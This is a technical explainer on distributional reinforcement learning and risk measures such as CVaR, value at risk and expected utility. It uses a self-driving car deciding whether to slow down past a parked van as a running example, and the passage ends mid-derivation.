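*The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (2023) separates the error of a mean computed from quantiles into two parts. The finite-sample error shrinks with more data, but the fixed-point error remains even after unlimited training. With 200 quantiles, the fixed-point error for the van is 5.01, about five times the true difference between the two actions.

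Once a pedestrian is in view and close, a crash may be quite likely, and 200 quantiles can describe that situation well. The collision drops out of the learned distribution in the update for the step before, which combines the very common case of a clear road with the very rare case of a pedestrian. Slowing down would also help most at that earlier step.

Real streets would require a far finer grid. US pedestrian statistics suggest a collision probability of very roughly one in 420 million per pass, and at that rate the lowest quantile would reflect the crash only if the grid had more than 210 million quantiles. Designers could instead place extra levels near zero, but they would have to know roughly how rare the crash is.

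### Bins that are too narrow or too wide

Bins avoid this threshold because a bin can hold a probability of any size. If the outermost bins lie at −5,000 and +10, they can exactly represent the distribution of outcomes from keeping speed. If the range stops at −1,000, the crash is counted as −1,000, and the mean becomes 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 8.99. With the Atari range of −10 to +10, the mean would be 9.98.

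Bellemare and colleagues described C51's limited range of returns as a possible advantage, since it lets designers treat all extreme returns as equivalent. That may be harmless in a game, but in driving it could give the same value to scraping a bumper and killing a pedestrian.

Widening the range to include the crash makes the bins too coarse to represent ordinary returns accurately. With 51 bins between −5,000 and +10, neighbouring bins are about 100 points apart. The certain return of 4 for slowing down falls between the bins at −90.2 and +10, so the procedure stores it as a 6% chance of −90.2 and a 94% chance of +10. The mean is still 4, but the safe action now appears risky. When Dabney and colleagues introduced IQN, they noted that C51 preserves the mean but overestimates the variance.

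### The Huber loss

The published versions of QR-DQN and IQN use a smoothed quantile loss called the quantile Huber loss. For errors smaller than a threshold κ, the loss grows with the square of the error, as in ordinary value learning. Beyond κ, which is usually 1, it grows linearly. Dabney and colleagues introduced it because the gradient of the plain quantile loss doesn't shrink as the error does, which they suspected might hinder a neural network.

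The smoothed loss no longer yields exact quantiles. With 200 outputs and κ at 1, the lowest output for keeping speed settles at 9.60 instead of 10, and the implied mean at 9.99. The collision lowers these values too little for anyone to recognise a death in them. *A Robust Quantile Huber Loss With Interpretable Parameter Adjustment* (2024) describes robustness against outliers as one of the attractions of this loss, but in the van example the outlier is the collision with the pedestrian.

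A κ larger than the whole range of returns would make the loss sensitive to the size of the crash again, and the lowest output would fall to about −1,420. The outputs would then be expectiles, which generalise the mean as quantiles generalise the median. They can't simply be treated as possible returns. In experiments reported in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a method that did so underestimated the spread, and its distribution collapsed toward a single point over successive Bellman updates.

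### How slowly the lowest quantile moves

Even with enough quantiles, the network has to move the lowest one all the way down to the crash. In the simplest form of quantile learning, which stores the quantiles in a table, the update is

new θᵢ = old θᵢ + η × (τᵢ − share of targets below old θᵢ)

where θᵢ is the i-th quantile and η is the learning rate. The expression in brackets always lies between −1 and 1, so no crash can move a quantile by more than η, whether the penalty is 5,000 or five million.

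With 1,000 quantiles, the lowest level is 0.0005. Suppose η is 1 and a whole pass counts as one step. Each uneventful pass then raises the lowest quantile by 0.0005 and each crash lowers it by 0.9995, so it falls by 0.0005 per pass on average. Moving from +10 to −5,000 takes about ten million passes, including some 10,000 crashes. An η of 100 cuts this to about 100,000 passes and 100 crashes, but makes all the quantiles fluctuate more. QR-DQN uses an optimiser that rescales its steps, so these figures don't apply to it directly. The size of the penalty still doesn't affect how strongly a crash pulls down a quantile above the crash's return, except in the small quadratic zone of the Huber loss.

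The same bound on updates makes quantile learning stable, because a single crash cannot move a quantile estimate far, the way it can move an ordinary value estimate. It also let Rowland and colleagues prove convergence under weaker assumptions than proofs for ordinary value learning typically need.

*A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives how fast the table version converges. With m quantiles and T updates of every situation, the largest error in any quantile shrinks roughly in proportion to √(m/T). Learning 1,000 quantiles therefore takes about five times as many updates as learning 200 for the same guarantee. Extreme quantiles are pulled less strongly toward their targets, but their random fluctuations are also smaller. The proof assumes that rewards vary continuously, so it does not cover a distribution with only two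 outcomes 5,010 points apart.

Sampling levels at random, as IQN does, creates another problem. Each draw has a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling in the worst thousandth, so fewer than 1% of training steps with eight draws include such a level. If the car chooses an action by averaging 32 draws, then even with a perfect network, the draws would leave out the crash in about 97% of decisions, giving a mean of +10. In the other 3%, the mean would be −147 or lower. A car that made ten decisions a second would therefore brake about once every three seconds, regardless of what was happening on the street. Using more draws would reduce this problem.

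### How accurate are learned distributions?

The predictions can be accurate in small problems. Dabney and colleagues tested quantile learning in a grid of two rooms with random gusts of wind, storing 32 quantiles for each position. Over 10,000 episodes, the learned distribution at the starting position moved close to the distribution they measured by running the policy 1,000 times.

Neural networks that learn while their policy changes are a harder case. In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (July 2026), Prasad audited 33 such agents, trained with QR-DQN, C51 or IQN on three games from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. Because a simulator can be saved and restarted, Prasad could return to a given moment, force an action, and let the agent play on from there 2,000 times. Prasad could then compare the measured returns with the predicted ones to check directly whether a predicted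 risk was real.

Prasad concentrated on moments where the agent's two best actions appear to trade risk against reward, as measured by the 1-Wasserstein distance between their return distributions minus the difference between their means. This measure is zero if one action's returns are at least as high at every quantile, so anyone who prefers higher returns can choose that action without considering risk. For the van, the distance between keeping speed and slowing down is 11.0 and the means differ by 0.99, so the measure is about 10.

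For each agent, Prasad ranked 2,000 game situations by the size of the predicted trade-off and tested 49 from across the ranking. The test refuted any prediction larger than the measured returns could support at 95% confidence. The table gives the share of predictions refuted in the top 2% of the ranking, followed by the share in the rest.

| Method | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
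| QR-DQN | 84%, 20% | 84%, 15% | 66%, 5% |
| C51 | 81%, 10% | 95%, 16% | 57%, 5% |
| IQN | 64%, 7% | 79%, 7% | 40%, 8% |

The test confirmed none of the predicted trade-offs in the 1,617 situations, and their predicted and measured sizes were practically uncorrelated. In some Breakout situations, the ball was already lost and all 2,000 continuations gave exactly the same return, but the network predicted two different spreads of outcomes.

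A high refutation rate at the top of the ranking is partly due to selection, because sorting predictions by size picks out the largest errors. Prasad checked this by shuffling each QR-DQN agent's predictions among its situations, which removes any link between the predictions and the actual risks. The test refuted 79% of the top predictions before shuffling and 81% after. The networks therefore did no better than chance at assigning their largest predicted risks to the right situations.

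To check whether the test can find a real risk, Prasad built a corridor in which an agent repeatedly chooses between a certain reward and a coin toss with the same average, with the size of the stake visible. There, the test confirmed 97% of the situations examined, and the correlation between predicted and true trade-offs was 0.92. QR-DQN can evidently learn a distribution well when the risk is frequent and visible. Prasad attributes the spurious risks in the games to the way all three methods train a neural network on its own changing predictions.

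The errors affected choices more in some games than in others. Prasad used the predictions to pick the action with the better average over its worst 10% of outcomes. The test covered situations high in the ranking where the measured returns clearly showed which action was better. In Breakout, QR-DQN picked correctly 81% of the time, compared with 44% for choosing by the mean. In Seaquest, QR-DQN was correct 34% of the time and the mean 63%, and in Asterix the two were about equal. Prasad found no way to tell from the network alone which of these cases applied. Training for caution, averaging five networks and rescaling the predictions all failed to make them reliable.

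This is strong evidence against taking a learned distribution at face value, but it concerns false risks that the network predicts more than real ones that it misses. If a network with 200 quantiles stored +10 in every one for keeping speed, it would show no trade-off with slowing down, and the situation would rank at the bottom, where Prasad tested few cases. The sample would also be too small to measure a rare collision reliably. If a collision happens once in a thousand restarts, 2,000 restarts contain two on average and none 14% of the time. The corridor's coin tosses are also nothing like a one-in-a-thousand event. A comparable audit of a driving policy would need far more restarts, concentrated on situations chosen for their real danger rather than the risk that the network predicts.

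### Better scores from the same average

C51, QR-DQN and the standard form of IQN choose the action with the highest mean, as an ordinary value network does, but they play much better. Dabney and colleagues list median scores on 57 Atari games, with human performance set at 100%. DQN, the standard network that learns only averages, scores 79%, compared with 178% for C51, 193% for QR-DQN and 218% for IQN.

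With exact calculations, learning the distribution could not improve a policy that uses only its mean. Bellemare and colleagues therefore looked to the neural network's approximations to explain why it helps in practice. Predicting many features of the return gives the network more to learn from at every step, which may help it extract more useful information from the screen. A distribution can also be a steadier target than an average when the observation leaves out something important, because the network can represent two possible outcomes at once instead of shifting its estimate between them. Classification losses like C51's are also relatively easy to minimise.

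None of these explanations is complete. With a single draw for each side of the update, IQN has about as many loss terms as DQN but still reached roughly three times DQN's long-term score on six games, so the number of predictions per step can't fully explain the improvement. *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (2019) concluded that a better-behaved loss cannot be the only reason for C51's success. Most of the evidence comes from deep networks, and *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) cautioned that the advantage may not extend to simpler tasks.

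C51 did particularly well on games with sparse rewards, such as Venture and Private Eye. Bellemare and colleagues suggested that distributions pass information about rare events back to earlier steps more effectively. The same effect would matter for driving if it held for rare crashes. But a higher score doesn't mean that the predicted distribution is right. Across Prasad's 33 agents, the score had almost no correlation (−0.07) with the share of top predictions that the audit refuted.

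## How does a return distribution become a driving decision?

The car can keep its speed past the parked van (usually +10, but −5,000 once in a thousand passes) or slow down (always +4). To choose, it needs a risk measure that turns each return distribution into one number. It then takes the action with the higher number, so its decision can depend as much on the risk measure as on the predicted distributions.

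### Common risk measures

In the table, Z is the return of an action, (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, F(z) is the probability of a return of z or less, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Slowing down scores 4 on every measure because its return is certain.

| Risk measure | Formula | Keep speed | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | E[Z] | 4.99 | Keep speed |
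| Mean minus variance, β = 0.001 | E[Z] − β × Var[Z] | −20.1 | Slow down |
| Value at risk, α = 0.01 | smallest z with F(z) ≥ α | +10 | Keep speed |
| CVaR, α = 0.7 | maximum over s of s − E[(s − Z)₊] / α | 2.84 | Slow down |
| CVaR, α = 0.01 | as above | −491 | Slow down |
| Wang distortion, λ = 1 | mean after replacing F(z) with Φ(Φ⁻¹(F(z)) + λ) | −82 | Slow down |
| Worst case | lowest return with a probability above zero | −5,000 | Slow down |

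Value at risk at 1% is the 1% quantile, which does not capture the collision. In the van example, keeping speed leads by 6 points under this measure, compared with 0.99 under the mean. Value at risk is therefore less cautious than the mean here, although finance made it popular as a measure of caution.

CVaR is the average of the worst share α of outcomes. Among the worst 1% of fast passes, a tenth are collisions and the rest are uneventful, so CVaR at α = 0.01 is 0.1 × (−5,000) + 0.9 × 10 = −491. For any α of 0.001 or more, the CVaR of a fast pass is 10 − 5.01/α. The car slows down whenever α is below 0.835, so even a mild setting such as 0.7 changes the decision.

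Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, also give an equivalent definition of CVaR as the lowest mean return that can result from changing the probabilities of the outcomes, if no probability may grow by a factor of more than 1/α. At α = 0.01, the probability of a collision can rise from 0.001 to 0.1. CVaR therefore protects against a network that underestimates the probability of a collision by a factor of up to 100. It gives no protection if the network assigns a collision zero probability, because multiplying zero by 100 leaves it unchanged.

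This limits what CVaR can do with little data. For the 37% of teams whose 1,000 fast passes include no collision, keeping speed scores +10 on every measure in the table. CVaR at 1% makes the cars of the other 63% slow down, while the mean does so for only 26% of all teams.

The Wang distortion comes from insurance pricing. It raises the probabilities of bad outcomes and lowers those of good ones, and the increase is proportionally larger for rarer bad outcomes. With λ = 1, a probability of 0.001 grows about 18-fold, to 0.018, while a probability of one in 420 million grows about 250-fold.

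The rough estimate from US pedestrian statistics was one in 420 million for a single pass. At that probability, with the penalty still at −5,000, only the worst case, of the measures in the table, would make the car slow down. CVaR at 1% would be 9.999, and α would have to be below about two in a million to change the decision. A setting that sounds strict, such as the worst 1% of outcomes, can therefore be almost risk-neutral if the event is rare enough.

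IQN makes CVaR easy to compute because the car can draw its quantile levels between 0 and α instead of between 0 and 1. At α = 0.01, a tenth of that range corresponds to the collision, so 32 draws all miss it in only 3% of decisions, compared with 97% when the car estimates the mean.

### What makes a risk measure reasonable?

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, argue that a robot's risk measure should satisfy certain axioms. They imagine an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the costs the robot might cause. The size of the deposit is the agency's measure of risk. Four of the axioms define what finance calls a coherent risk measure:

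- **Monotonicity:** if one robot never costs more than another, whatever happens, its deposit is no larger.
- **Translation invariance:** an extra cost of $100 that is certain raises the deposit by $100.
- **Positive homogeneity:** doubling every possible cost doubles the deposit.
- **Subadditivity:** the deposit for two robots together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits.

Majumdar and Pavone add two more axioms. If two costs always rise and fall together, the deposit for both must equal the sum of their separate deposits, because neither cost offsets the other. Two robots with the same distribution of costs must also have the same deposit. The mean, CVaR and the worst case satisfy all six axioms. Every measure that satisfies them is a weighted mixture of CVaRs at different levels.

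Mean minus variance violates most of them, including monotonicity. In one of their examples, four equally likely outcomes have costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 under controller A, and 2, 2, 3 and 4 under controller B. A is better in the first outcome and equal in the rest. But A's costs vary more, so the mean plus the variance is 3.75 for A and 3.44 for B. A robot that minimises this sum therefore chooses B.

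Subadditivity is the only coherence axiom that value at risk fails, but the failure can matter a great deal on a street with several vans. If the passes are independent, ten passes at full speed carry a 0.996% chance of at least one collision, and the 1% value at risk of the total return is +100. With an eleventh van, the chance rises to 1.09% and the value at risk drops to −4,900. A car that judged each van separately would score every pass at +10 and never slow down.

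One argument for the axioms is that a robot that violates them can make choices nobody would defend. Another is that regulators may one day prescribe a risk measure, as the Basel Committee did for banks when it replaced value at risk with CVaR in its 2014 guidelines on market risk.

But the axioms do not determine what the car should do beside the van, because they permit both the mean and the worst case as risk measures. A car using the mean would keep its speed, while one using the worst case would not, however unlikely a collision was. Majumdar and Pavone note that a car that always used the worst case would never leave the garage. They suggest learning the measure from how people weigh risks in the same setting.

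Other objections concern how well ideas from finance fit driving. The deposit only makes sense if every cost, including a death, can be expressed in money. Majumdar and Pavone justify subadditivity by saying that one robot can make up for another's failure, but they doubt that this applies to low-level control, where a robot cannot perform the parts of a task separately. It hardly applies to pedestrians either, since passing one van safely does not help someone hit at the next. Under the rule about equal distributions, a danger to a passenger who chose the ride also counts the same as an equal danger to a child on the pavement. Subadditivity still seems worth keeping, if only because it rules out the jump between ten vans and eleven.

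### The whole trip or each step

So far, the car has made one decision. On a real trip it makes thousands, and a designer can apply a risk measure to them in two ways. Static CVaR looks at the total return of the whole trip and averages the worst share α of trips. Dynamic CVaR applies the measure again at every step:

D(s, a) = CVaR_α [ r + γD(s′, a′) ]

Here D(s, a) is the risk-adjusted value of an action, and a′ is the next action with the highest D. The two versions can give different results, even beside the van.

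Suppose the first part of a trip earns +20 in normal traffic, which happens nine times in ten, and 0 if there is a delay. The car then reaches the van. There is no discounting, and α is 0.1. The car could follow any of four plans:

| Plan for the van | Static CVaR of the trip |
|---|---|
| Always slow down | 4 |
| Keep speed only after a delay | 4.99 |
| Keep speed only after normal traffic | −40.9 |
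| Always keep speed | −39.9 |

The best plan under static CVaR is to keep speed only after a delay. Under this plan, the delayed trips are exactly the worst tenth. Static CVaR averages the outcomes of those trips, so after a delay the car chooses the action with the better average outcome, which is keeping speed.

If a delay does happen and the car reaches the van, recalculating with α = 0.1 gives a score of −40.1 for keeping speed and 4 for slowing down. The plan that was best at the start of the trip is no longer best, although nothing unexpected has happened. Researchers call this time inconsistency. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an abstract example with the same structure, in which the best plan has a CVaR of 0.7 at the start, but a decision-maker who recalculates on the way abandons it and ends up with 0.

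A car could stick to the original plan by changing α during the trip. In the van example, α would rise from 0.1 to 1 after a delay, making the car risk-neutral from then on. This is mathematically correct but undesirable on a street, because a pedestrian's safety would depend on whether the car had been stuck in traffic ten minutes earlier. With α = 0.01, the best plan would be to slow down in both cases, but the problem could recur with other numbers.

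Dynamic CVaR avoids the inconsistency. *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea, 2022) gives the formal requirement. If plans A and B bring the same rewards until some later time, and the measure will rank A at least as high as B at that time whatever has happened by then, it must also rank A at least as high as B now. In the van example, dynamic CVaR gives slowing down a score of 4 after either start, so the car slows down every time.

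The disadvantage of dynamic CVaR is that its caution accumulates over successive steps. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) illustrates this with two successive coin tosses that lead to four equally likely costs, the two highest being 2 and 4. With α = 0.5, static CVaR averages the worst half of the outcomes, giving a cost of 3. Dynamic CVaR assumes the worse result at both tosses, giving 4.

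The same thing happens beside the van if the outcome is revealed in two stages. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in 1% of passes and the car, at full speed, hits a tenth of them. The probability of a collision is still 0.001, and static CVaR at α = 0.1 is still −40.1. In the dynamic calculation, once a pedestrian is visible, the worst tenth of outcomes are all collisions, so that situation scores −5,000. One step earlier, that situation makes up a tenth of the worst tenth, so keeping speed scores −491, the same as a single step at α = 0.01.

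A car makes many decisions a second, so the effect can become extreme. Gagne and Dayan extend their example with a loss of 5 that has a probability of only 0.001 even from the middle of the tree. Dynamic CVaR at α = 0.1 carries this loss back to the start, and the decision-maker accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid it. With the same α, a car that decides twenty times a second may also drive more timidly than one that decides ten times a second. Majumdar and Pavone recommend the dynamic form, though they concede that its numbers are harder to interpret. Dynamic CVaR doesn't always err toward caution, since it is sometimes higher than the true CVaR of the trip.

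### Choosing the best CVaR at every step

A simpler method uses the distribution of the remaining return, which a distributional reinforcement learning network already predicts for each action. At each step, the car can compute the CVaR of each action and take the best one. The 2018 paper that introduced IQN proposed this, and *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (2019) uses it in a variant of C51.

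*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) proved that this method does not always produce the best policy for either static or dynamic CVaR. The counterexamples involve two gambles, each with a probability p of going badly. The return is 0 if both go badly and 1 otherwise. A safe option gives a small certain return. With p = 0.1, a safe return of 0.01 and α = 0.05, the examples give the following results.

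If the choice comes after the first gamble has gone badly, the second gamble has a 10% chance of returning 0. Its worst 5% of outcomes are therefore all 0, so the step-by-step method takes the safe 0.01. But a plan to take the second gamble has a static CVaR of 0.8, because measured from the start it returns 0 only 1% of the time. The plan to play safe has a static CVaR of only 0.01, so the step-by-step method misses the best static plan.

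If the choice comes before both gambles, the method compares the CVaR of the full distribution, 0.8, with the safe 0.01, and gambles. Dynamic CVaR scores the gambles at 0 because it assumes that each one goes badly, so it ranks the safe option higher. The method therefore misses the best policy under dynamic CVaR. In effect, it evaluates the whole remaining trip, as static CVaR does, but restarts the calculation at every step without accounting for what has already happened.

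Lim and Malik's experiments also showed this difference. On the Atari game Asterix, they trained agents for 30 million steps to maximise the average of the worst quarter of their returns. Agents that chose the best CVaR at every step did worse on that measure than agents that ignored risk, and their mean return was also lower. With only three training runs per method, this is weak evidence about games in general. A corrected method also did better in a second test, on deciding when to exercise stock options, particularly at low α.

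### Keeping track of the reward so far

The correction adds one number to the policy's inputs. It uses the formula for CVaR, s − E[(s − Z)₊]/α, where s is a threshold for the return Z. For a fixed s, maximising this expression means minimising the average shortfall, the amount by which the return falls below s. The Bellman equation can handle this average if the added input is the threshold that remains after the rewards collected so far. After each reward r, a threshold of s becomes (s − r)/γ. The best initial s is the α-quantile of the trip's return, so the algorithm alternates between improving the policy and updating the initial s.

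In the trip with the possible delay, the right threshold at α = 0.1 is 10. After normal traffic the car has already collected 20, so slowing down never leaves it below the threshold. Keeping speed has an average shortfall of 0.001 × 4,990 = 4.99, so the car slows down. After a delay the car has collected nothing, and slowing down leaves it 6 short. Keeping speed leaves it short only if there is a collision, which makes the average shortfall 0.001 × 5,010 = 5.01, so the car keeps its speed, as the best static plan requires.

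Lim and Malik built this into a quantile network that chooses each action by its average shortfall. They showed that, under certain conditions, the best policy is a stable solution of their training update, but left open whether training always reaches it.

Another popular approach tracks the current risk level instead of the reward. This is convenient because the level lies between 0 and 1, a range that is easy to divide into a fine grid. In 2023, Hau and colleagues used a small counterexample to disprove the claim, made in several papers, that a fine enough grid would give the best policy. The calculation correctly evaluates a policy that ignores the risk level, but it goes wrong when the algorithm also uses it to choose actions, because the algorithm can then adapt each action to a reweighting of the probabilities instead of finding a policy that withstands the reweighting. Methods that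 track the accumulated reward do not have this flaw. The error also affects published work on motion planning for automated vehicles.

The risk-level approach was meant to provide a single policy for every degree of caution, so that an operator could change α without retraining. Godbout and Durand (2025) proved in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that this is impossible in general if the policy depends only on the situation and the current risk level. In their example, trips that start with α at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all arrive in the same situation with a risk level of 0.5, but each requires a different action. Godbout and Durand advise training a separate policy for each intended level of risk.

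*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) makes that advice seem too broad. Its policy tracks the accumulated reward, and one training run covers all risk levels, because a different α only changes the threshold at the start of the trip. The method also credits each step with the change in shortfall it causes, whereas the older version provides a training signal only at the end of a trip. The algorithms still divide the accumulated reward into a grid and store values in a table, so they are much simpler than a neural network that drives using camera images.

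Designers who want something between the mean and a strict CVaR can mix the two. An equal mixture of the mean and CVaR at 1% would give keeping speed a score of −243. In *Beyond CVaR*, Moghimi and Ku (2025) train a quantile network for such mixtures, again by tracking the accumulated reward. In the idealised version of their algorithm, each round of training leaves the policy at least as good as before, but training may not reach the best possible policy.

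Training can also adjust the policy directly, without a rule for choosing the best action. In *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Yu, Xiao and Ying (2024) use a learned distribution to compute how the CVaR of the whole trip changes with the policy's weights. They prove that their algorithm gets arbitrarily close to a point where small adjustments bring no further improvement. Their policies depend only on the current situation, so they cannot represent the plan that slows down after normal traffic and keeps speed after a delay.

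### A risk measure in training or only while driving

A team can use CVaR during training, or train an ordinary risk-neutral network and apply CVaR only when the car chooses its actions. The second option lets the team use one network with any α. But an action's return distribution depends on what the car does afterwards, and a risk-neutral network predicts it for a car that keeps choosing actions by their mean return rather than by CVaR.

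Suppose the car can turn into the street with the parked van or take a detour that always returns +1. A network trained on the mean predicts returns for a car that keeps its speed past the van, so for turning into the street it predicts +10 with a one-in-a-thousand chance of −5,000. At α = 0.01 this scores −491, so the car takes the detour. The prediction was accurate for a risk-neutral car, but this car would have applied the same measure again beside the van, slowed down and earned +4.

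If the training update also chooses the next action by CVaR, the network learns that the car will slow down, and turning into the street scores 4. This removes the mismatch in the example, but Lim and Malik showed that this step-by-step method can miss the best policy. The predictions also depend on the α used in training, so changing α afterwards brings the mismatch back.

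## Would the average be enough if the collision penalty were right?

Ranking actions by CVaR at 1% makes the car slow down for the parked van, but so does ranking them by expected return with a collision penalty above 5,990. Raising the penalty is also far simpler than learning return distributions, choosing a risk measure and tracking the reward collected so far. This raises the question of whether a risk measure does more than make up for a penalty that was too small.

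### The argument from consistent preferences

The best-known defence of the average is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate it for an agent's possible histories, which for a car would be whole drives. The theorem concerns preferences between gambles that meet four conditions:

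- Completeness: of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the person prefers.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

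A person's preferences meet all four conditions exactly when we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Only the zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary.

Beside the van, the continuity axiom implies that at some collision probability, keeping speed is as good as slowing down. Designers who put that probability at p* should set the penalty at 6/p* − 10. If they choose one in 100,000, for example, the penalty is 599,990. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* applied the same axiom in reverse, using published penalties to calculate how many crashes would be acceptable under them. On this view, the penalty already includes all the aversion to a collision, and a car that also used CVaR would count that aversion twice.

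Majumdar and Pavone doubt that the average is enough. They ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a car's average behaviour is not to crash, and they warn that reshaping costs to make a robot cautious can turn into "cost function hacking". That complaint is fair when engineers adjust penalties by feel, but weaker when the penalty is derived from a stated break-even probability. A large enough penalty also makes the average very sensitive to rare crashes.

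Someone could also reject the axioms. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a single reward can express every goal only if all goals can be compared on a common scale. A person who refuses to accept any risk of a death to save a few seconds of travel time would reject the continuity axiom, whatever the collision penalty.

### A fleet that makes the same choice many times

The average is a good guide for a company running a fleet, even if it may seem a poor one for a single car passing a single van. If the company's cars keep their speed past ten million vans, with a collision probability of 0.001 per van, they will hit about 10,000 pedestrians. The standard deviation is only 100, so the number will almost certainly lie between 9,700 and 10,300. Anyone who finds that number unacceptable evidently thinks that a penalty of 5,000 is too small, and can raise it and still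 use the average.

A risk-averse measure of the fleet's total return can favour the same choice as the average. Over ten million passes, the average return per pass in the worst 1% of cases is still about 4.86, which is better than the 4 for slowing down. CVaR at 1% therefore favours keeping speed if the company applies it to the fleet's total, but slowing down if each car applies it to each pass. Applied to the total, it starts to favour keeping speed at roughly 180,000 passes. A company that wants to protect itself against a bad year therefore has no reason to make every car apply CVaR to each pass.

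This argument works only if the expected number of collisions is large, and a large number of passes doesn't guarantee that. At the rough estimate of one collision per 420 million passes, the expected number in ten million passes is 0.024, so the fleet will probably have none. For the expected number to reach 10,000, the fleet would have to make 4.2 trillion passes. At ten parked vehicles per mile, that would take about an eighth of the miles driven in the United States in a year.

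The argument also assumes that the passes are independent, but cars that run the same network share its mistakes. Suppose the designers think the collision probability is equally likely to be 0.0005 or 0.0015. Ten million passes then bring about 5,000 collisions or about 15,000, and a larger fleet does not narrow the gap. The expected return per pass is still 4.99, but the fleet's CVaR at 1% falls to about 2.5, so the two rules disagree again however many cars there are. Majumdar and Pavone's axiom about costs that rise and fall together covers this case. Under it, spreading a risk over robots that fail together does not reduce the measured risk.

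### CVaR as a larger penalty

For an action with two outcomes, a little algebra shows how CVaR relates to the mean. Write p for the collision probability and L for the penalty. As long as p is no larger than α, the worst share α of passes contains every collision, and collisions make up p/α of it:

mean = 10 − p × (L + 10)

CVaR = 10 − (p/α) × (L + 10)

CVaR is therefore the mean with the collision probability raised from p to p/α. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) describes CVaR this way for any distribution, as a mean with min(τ/α, 1) replacing each cumulative probability τ.

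A risk-neutral car gives the same score if its designers raise the penalty instead:

L′ = (L + 10)/α − 10

With L at 5,000, an α of 0.7 is equivalent to a penalty of about 7,147, and an α of 0.01 to one of about 501,000. The formula no longer contains the probability p, so for a given α, one larger penalty matches CVaR on every street where collisions are rarer than α. On these streets, arguing for CVaR at 1% over the mean amounts to arguing for a penalty about 100 times as large.

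The two rules diverge when p exceeds α. The worst share α of outcomes then consists entirely of collisions, so CVaR stays at −5,000 even if collisions become more likely.

| Collision probability | Mean, penalty 5,000 | CVaR at α = 0.01, penalty 5,000 | Mean, penalty 500,990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 9.5 | −40.1 | −40.1 |
| 0.001 | 4.99 | −491 | −491 |
| 0.01 | −40.1 | −5,000 | −5,000 |
| 0.05 | −241 | −5,000 | −25,040 |
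| 0.5 | −2,495 | −5,000 | −250,490 |

With α at 1% or less, CVaR scores a 1% risk of collision the same as a 50% risk. This matters most in an emergency. Suppose a pedestrian is already in the road. Gentle braking leaves a 50% chance of hitting them, while hard braking leaves a 2% chance but adds a one-point penalty for discomfort. Hard braking is far better on average, but CVaR at 1% is −5,000 for gentle braking and −5,001 for hard braking, so the car brakes gently. A penalty that grows with impact speed would help, because hard braking also makes the worst collisions less severe. Mixing CVaR with the mean would also help, because the mean accounts for the difference in collision risk.

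CVaR also makes a car averse to bad outcomes that harm nobody. For example, of two routes that endanger no one, one might return +10 nine times in ten and +2 when there is a queue, while the other always returns +5. The first has a mean of 9.2 but a CVaR at 1% of 2, so a car that maximizes CVaR takes the second. A larger collision penalty would not change this choice.

### A penalty tuned on one street

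A practical objection to the mean is that designers do not know the collision probabilities in advance. Suppose they test the car on a street where p is 0.001 and raise the penalty to 6,500, which makes the car slow down. With the same penalty on a street where p is 0.0005, keeping speed has an expected return of 6.7, so the car does not slow down.

Whether that is a failure depends on where the 6,500 came from. If it reflects how bad the designers think a collision is, the second street is safe enough by their own standard. If they raised the number until the car behaved well, they cannot use it to judge safety on other streets. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* warns that such trial and error may overfit the reward to the setting where the designers tested it. The mean depends on a correct penalty, and its defenders cannot assume that the usual way of designing rewards will produce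 one.

But CVaR can be badly tuned in the same way. A team could keep the penalty at 5,000 and lower α to 0.7 to make the car slow down on the first street. On the second street, CVaR for keeping speed would be 6.4, and the car would again keep its speed. Changing α has the same effect here as changing the penalty.

The case for CVaR is stronger when designers distrust their probability estimates. Majumdar and Pavone point out that people tend to avoid gambles with unknown odds, a pattern that expected utility does not explain. CVaR guards against probability estimates for bad outcomes that are too low by a factor of up to 1/α. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024), a review of risk measures for robots, notes that every coherent risk measure has a similar worst-case interpretation. If the only possible outcomes are a rare collision and no collision, multiplying the collision penalty still gives the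 same protection. With many kinds of outcome, however, the multiplied penalty protects only against errors in the estimated probability of a collision, while CVaR also covers other losses.

### Where no fixed utility will do

CVaR cannot match a larger penalty in general, because it violates the independence axiom. With α = 0.1, slowing down scores 4 and keeping speed scores −40.1. Suppose the car reaches the van on only one trip in ten, and the other nine trips earn 24 regardless. As with the delayed trips earlier, CVaR then averages only the trips that reach the van, so slowing down still scores 4 but keeping speed scores 4.99. Adding the same 90% chance of 24 to both options reversed their ranking.

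No utility function u can produce both rankings. The ranking with the van alone requires

u(4) > 0.999u(10) + 0.001u(−5,000)

and the ranking with the extra trips requires

0.1u(4) + 0.9u(24) < 0.1 × [0.999u(10) + 0.001u(−5,000)] + 0.9u(24)

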